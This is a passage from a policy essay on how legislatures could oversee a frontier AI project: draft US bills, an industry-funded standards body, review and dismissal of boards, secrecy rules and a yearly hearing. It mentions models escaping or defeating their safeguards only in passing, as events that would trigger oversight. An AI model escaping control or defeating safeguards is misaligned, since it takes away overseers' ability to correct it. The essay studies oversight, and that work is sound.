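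The MONITOR Act would let legislators make the simplest check, which is whether each released model had an approval. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had earlier called for independent monitors inside AI companies. An approval would show that the regulator was satisfied, so legislators would then have to judge the regulator.

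Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the government could require a company to keep the growth of its models' capabilities within a stated limit. METR's work at Anthropic suggests this would be difficult to enforce. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how it analysed the data. If the legal limit had been 1.5 times, Anthropic could have claimed to be under it and a critic could have claimed it was over, both using reasonable methods. The draft also allows limits on development inputs such as computing power, which are easier to verify.

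Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor, said that companies should show "they've done their homework" before models go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the measures would not start for 18 months, and by then the models concerned would be several generations old. But the commerce secretary would almost immediately get the power to halt a dangerous model.

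The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors have since revised, has the most detailed plan for informing Congress. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists yearly audits, published with redactions, and a yearly report by the comptroller general on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry. Congress would also receive every emergency order against a model and a report twice a year on how the government had used its emergency powers. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding of danger.

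At a hearing on such an order, the secretary would have to justify the restriction, whereas in Hastings-Woodhouse's design the project's staff have to justify going ahead. The difference matters because when nobody can estimate the risk well, whoever has to prove the case will often lose.

The July version told verifiers to judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, praised the bill for applying the same public standard to companies and verifiers, and for letting the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate in practice. But the standard requires comparing two quantities that nobody can measure. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, and if a catastrophe was the first sign that one of them had been wrong, revoking its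 licence would come too late.

All the proposals depend on methods that researchers are still inventing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized OpenAI's plan for federal regulation for relying on audits and severe-risk evaluations whose methods did not yet exist. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, concedes that nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a system safe, and argues that licensing private verifiers would bring money and talent into the field. It may, but a licensed verifier without a good method would still issue opinions, and legislators might give them too much weight.

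### A standards body paid for by the industry

In July 2026 the White House was considering a plan modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. Thomas fills in many of the details for an AI version. Independent governors would outnumber industry ones by two or three. A government supervisor would approve every rule. It could also demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. A charge on providers of computing power would pay for the body, so that no single developer controlled its funding.

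Legislators could check who sat on the board, what rules the supervisor had asked for and when it received them. The supervisor would have to give reasons for its own rules and invite public comment. Thomas proposes keeping most disputes with developers in a process aimed at settlement, so legislators would probably hear little about the violations themselves.

The FINRA model suits a field of competing companies better than a single project. One of Thomas's main reasons for expecting the body to enforce its rules is that developers want their rivals scrutinised. A dominant AGI project would have no such rivals, and if it were the only member, it would elect all the industry governors and employ most of the experts.

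In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) worry about the regulator's independence even with several companies in the industry. They compare the plan for the regulator to credit rating, where companies issuing bonds paid for their own ratings, with bad results in the 2008 crisis. They would pay for the work of defining "safe" entirely with money from outside the industry, and let AI companies pay only for shared testing equipment. They also advise the regulator to certify processes and continuous monitoring rather than one model's score on one day, because the models change between measurements. For the same reason, a legislature might do better to ask whether an AGI project's monitoring ran all year than whether its latest model passed in March.

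### Reviewing, overriding and removing the board

Some mistakes become visible only over several years, so a legislature could appoint outsiders every five years or so to review the whole arrangement, as the Bank of England's Court asked Bernanke to review its forecasting. The reviewers should examine a few decisions chosen at random as well as the famous ones, since a board prepares its best defence for the decisions it expects people to ask about. Five years is a long time for an AGI project, so certain events, such as a model escaping or several board members resigning, should trigger an early review.

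Elected politicians may also need to overrule a board in an emergency. In extreme economic circumstances, the British Treasury can instruct the Bank of England on interest rates by an order that Parliament must approve within 28 days and that expires after three months. New Zealand's 1989 Act similarly let the government replace the price-stability objective for up to a year, but only by a published order.

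An AGI project needs a rule that makes it easier to order a stop than to order the project to proceed, because a mistaken order to proceed is much more dangerous than a mistaken order to stop. The law could let a minister stop the project at once, subject to a vote within a month, but require the legislature's approval before anyone overrules the board's decision to wait.

Dismissal is the strongest sanction and the hardest to design. The board needs protection from politicians who would dismiss members over a disagreement, but if politicians can't dismiss members at all, nobody can correct a reckless board. Without a reliable measure of safety, politicians would soon treat disagreement as "poor performance". It would be safer to limit the grounds for dismissal to breaches that a court could establish, such as lying to the legislature, withholding a finding from the evaluators, or letting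 the project continue after one of the board's own stopping conditions had been met.

Such a list may not be enough in the United States. Thomas writes that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. Thomas would therefore rely on the independence of the standards body's non-profit board, whose members only the board could remove. This would protect the members from the president, but Congress couldn't remove them either, and a board that had become too relaxed about danger would be unlikely to remove anyone for it.

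### Does judging procedure only produce paperwork?

One objection to most of these tools is that they examine how the board decides, not whether it decides well. A board can publish reasons, commission a safety case, answer every objection and still be wrong. Nimrod shows that the procedure can even make people less careful, because a finished document looks like proof that somebody has dealt with the danger.

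In experiments by the psychologists Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996), people who had to justify how they reached a judgement tended to make better ones, whereas having to answer for the outcome didn't help and sometimes hurt. Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) found the opposite in a larger study, which randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their methods, their accuracy or both. People judged on accuracy made better forecasts than those judged on method, and the gap grew over time, but those judged on method were better at sharing what they knew. People judged on both forecast more accurately than the method group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

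Unlike the tournament's participants, who regularly learned whether they had been right, an AGI project's board would not learn about a catastrophe until too late. But it would learn about many smaller things, such as drills, near misses, delays and its own forecasts. The study therefore supports combining checks on procedure with checks on every real outcome that arrives in time to be useful. It also helps if the questioners are hard to predict, because a board that knows the questions in advance can prepare a document for each one, which is much of what went wrong with Nimrod.

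### Secrets

An AGI project would have better reasons for secrecy than a central bank. A detailed account of how a model defeated its safeguards might help someone else defeat them. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with access to every leading model before its release would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They propose defining three levels of disclosure before the first secret finding: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. Otherwise, they expect the classified level to grow.

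Briefing a few legislators in private is not enough by itself. In 2003 the Bush administration briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on a secret surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he felt unable to evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. A legislator briefed on an AI model's hacking abilities would be in much the same position. The committee would need its own technical staff with security clearance. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment to explain such subjects, but stopped funding it in 1995.

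Secrecy can often end after a fixed time. In autumn 2008 the Bank of England secretly lent almost £62 billion to two failing banks, because news of the loans might have started a run on them. It disclosed the loans about a year later, when the danger had passed. An AGI project could likewise publish a weakness after repairing it and warning others. Each redaction in an evaluator's report should have an expiry date, and an inspector with clearance should say publicly whether the redacted material supports the published conclusion. METR's report shows the need for these safeguards, because the most informative evidence may also be what a company most wants to hide.

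### A hearing without a headline figure

A yearly hearing could combine these tools. A month beforehand, the board would send the committee its decisions and votes, the safety cases and the arguments against them, and its forecasts for the coming year. The evaluators would send their own report directly, so the board could not edit it. The committee's staff would pick several decisions at random and read all the material behind them.

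The evaluators would testify first, followed by any board member who had voted against a major decision. The chair would speak last and would have to respond to what the others had said. Part of the hearing would be private, but the committee would publish a list of the subjects it had covered there. Its questions might include these:

| Question | Answer that should worry the committee |
|---|---|
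| What did last year's drills show? | The staff missed the time limit, or knew the date |
| How did the board's forecasts turn out? | An outside panel did clearly better |
| What would have made the board stop? | Nothing that outsiders thought likely |
| What did the evaluators ask to see and not get? | Anything without a written reason and an expiry date |
| Which staff objection came closest to changing a decision? | The chair can't name one |

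None of these answers would prove the board was doing a bad job. A chair might have no objection to name because the year had been quiet. The committee should therefore have responses milder than dismissal. It could demand a written explanation within 60 days, order an early review, or require the board to get the regulator's agreement before training a larger model. It would vote on each measure and publish its reasons, so that voters could judge the committee as well.

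Adding up the answers to produce a grade would probably be a mistake. A board that saw a grade of 92 could ignore the worst answer, and within a few years the staff would be working to raise the grade.

The hearing is most likely to fail because politicians lose interest. After several years without an accident, ambitious legislators would move to other committees, and ministers would ask why the project still needed so many inspectors. Lobbying against bank regulation grows in similarly quiet periods. The statute should therefore fix the date of the hearing and the budget for the committee's staff, so that cancelling either would require a public vote.
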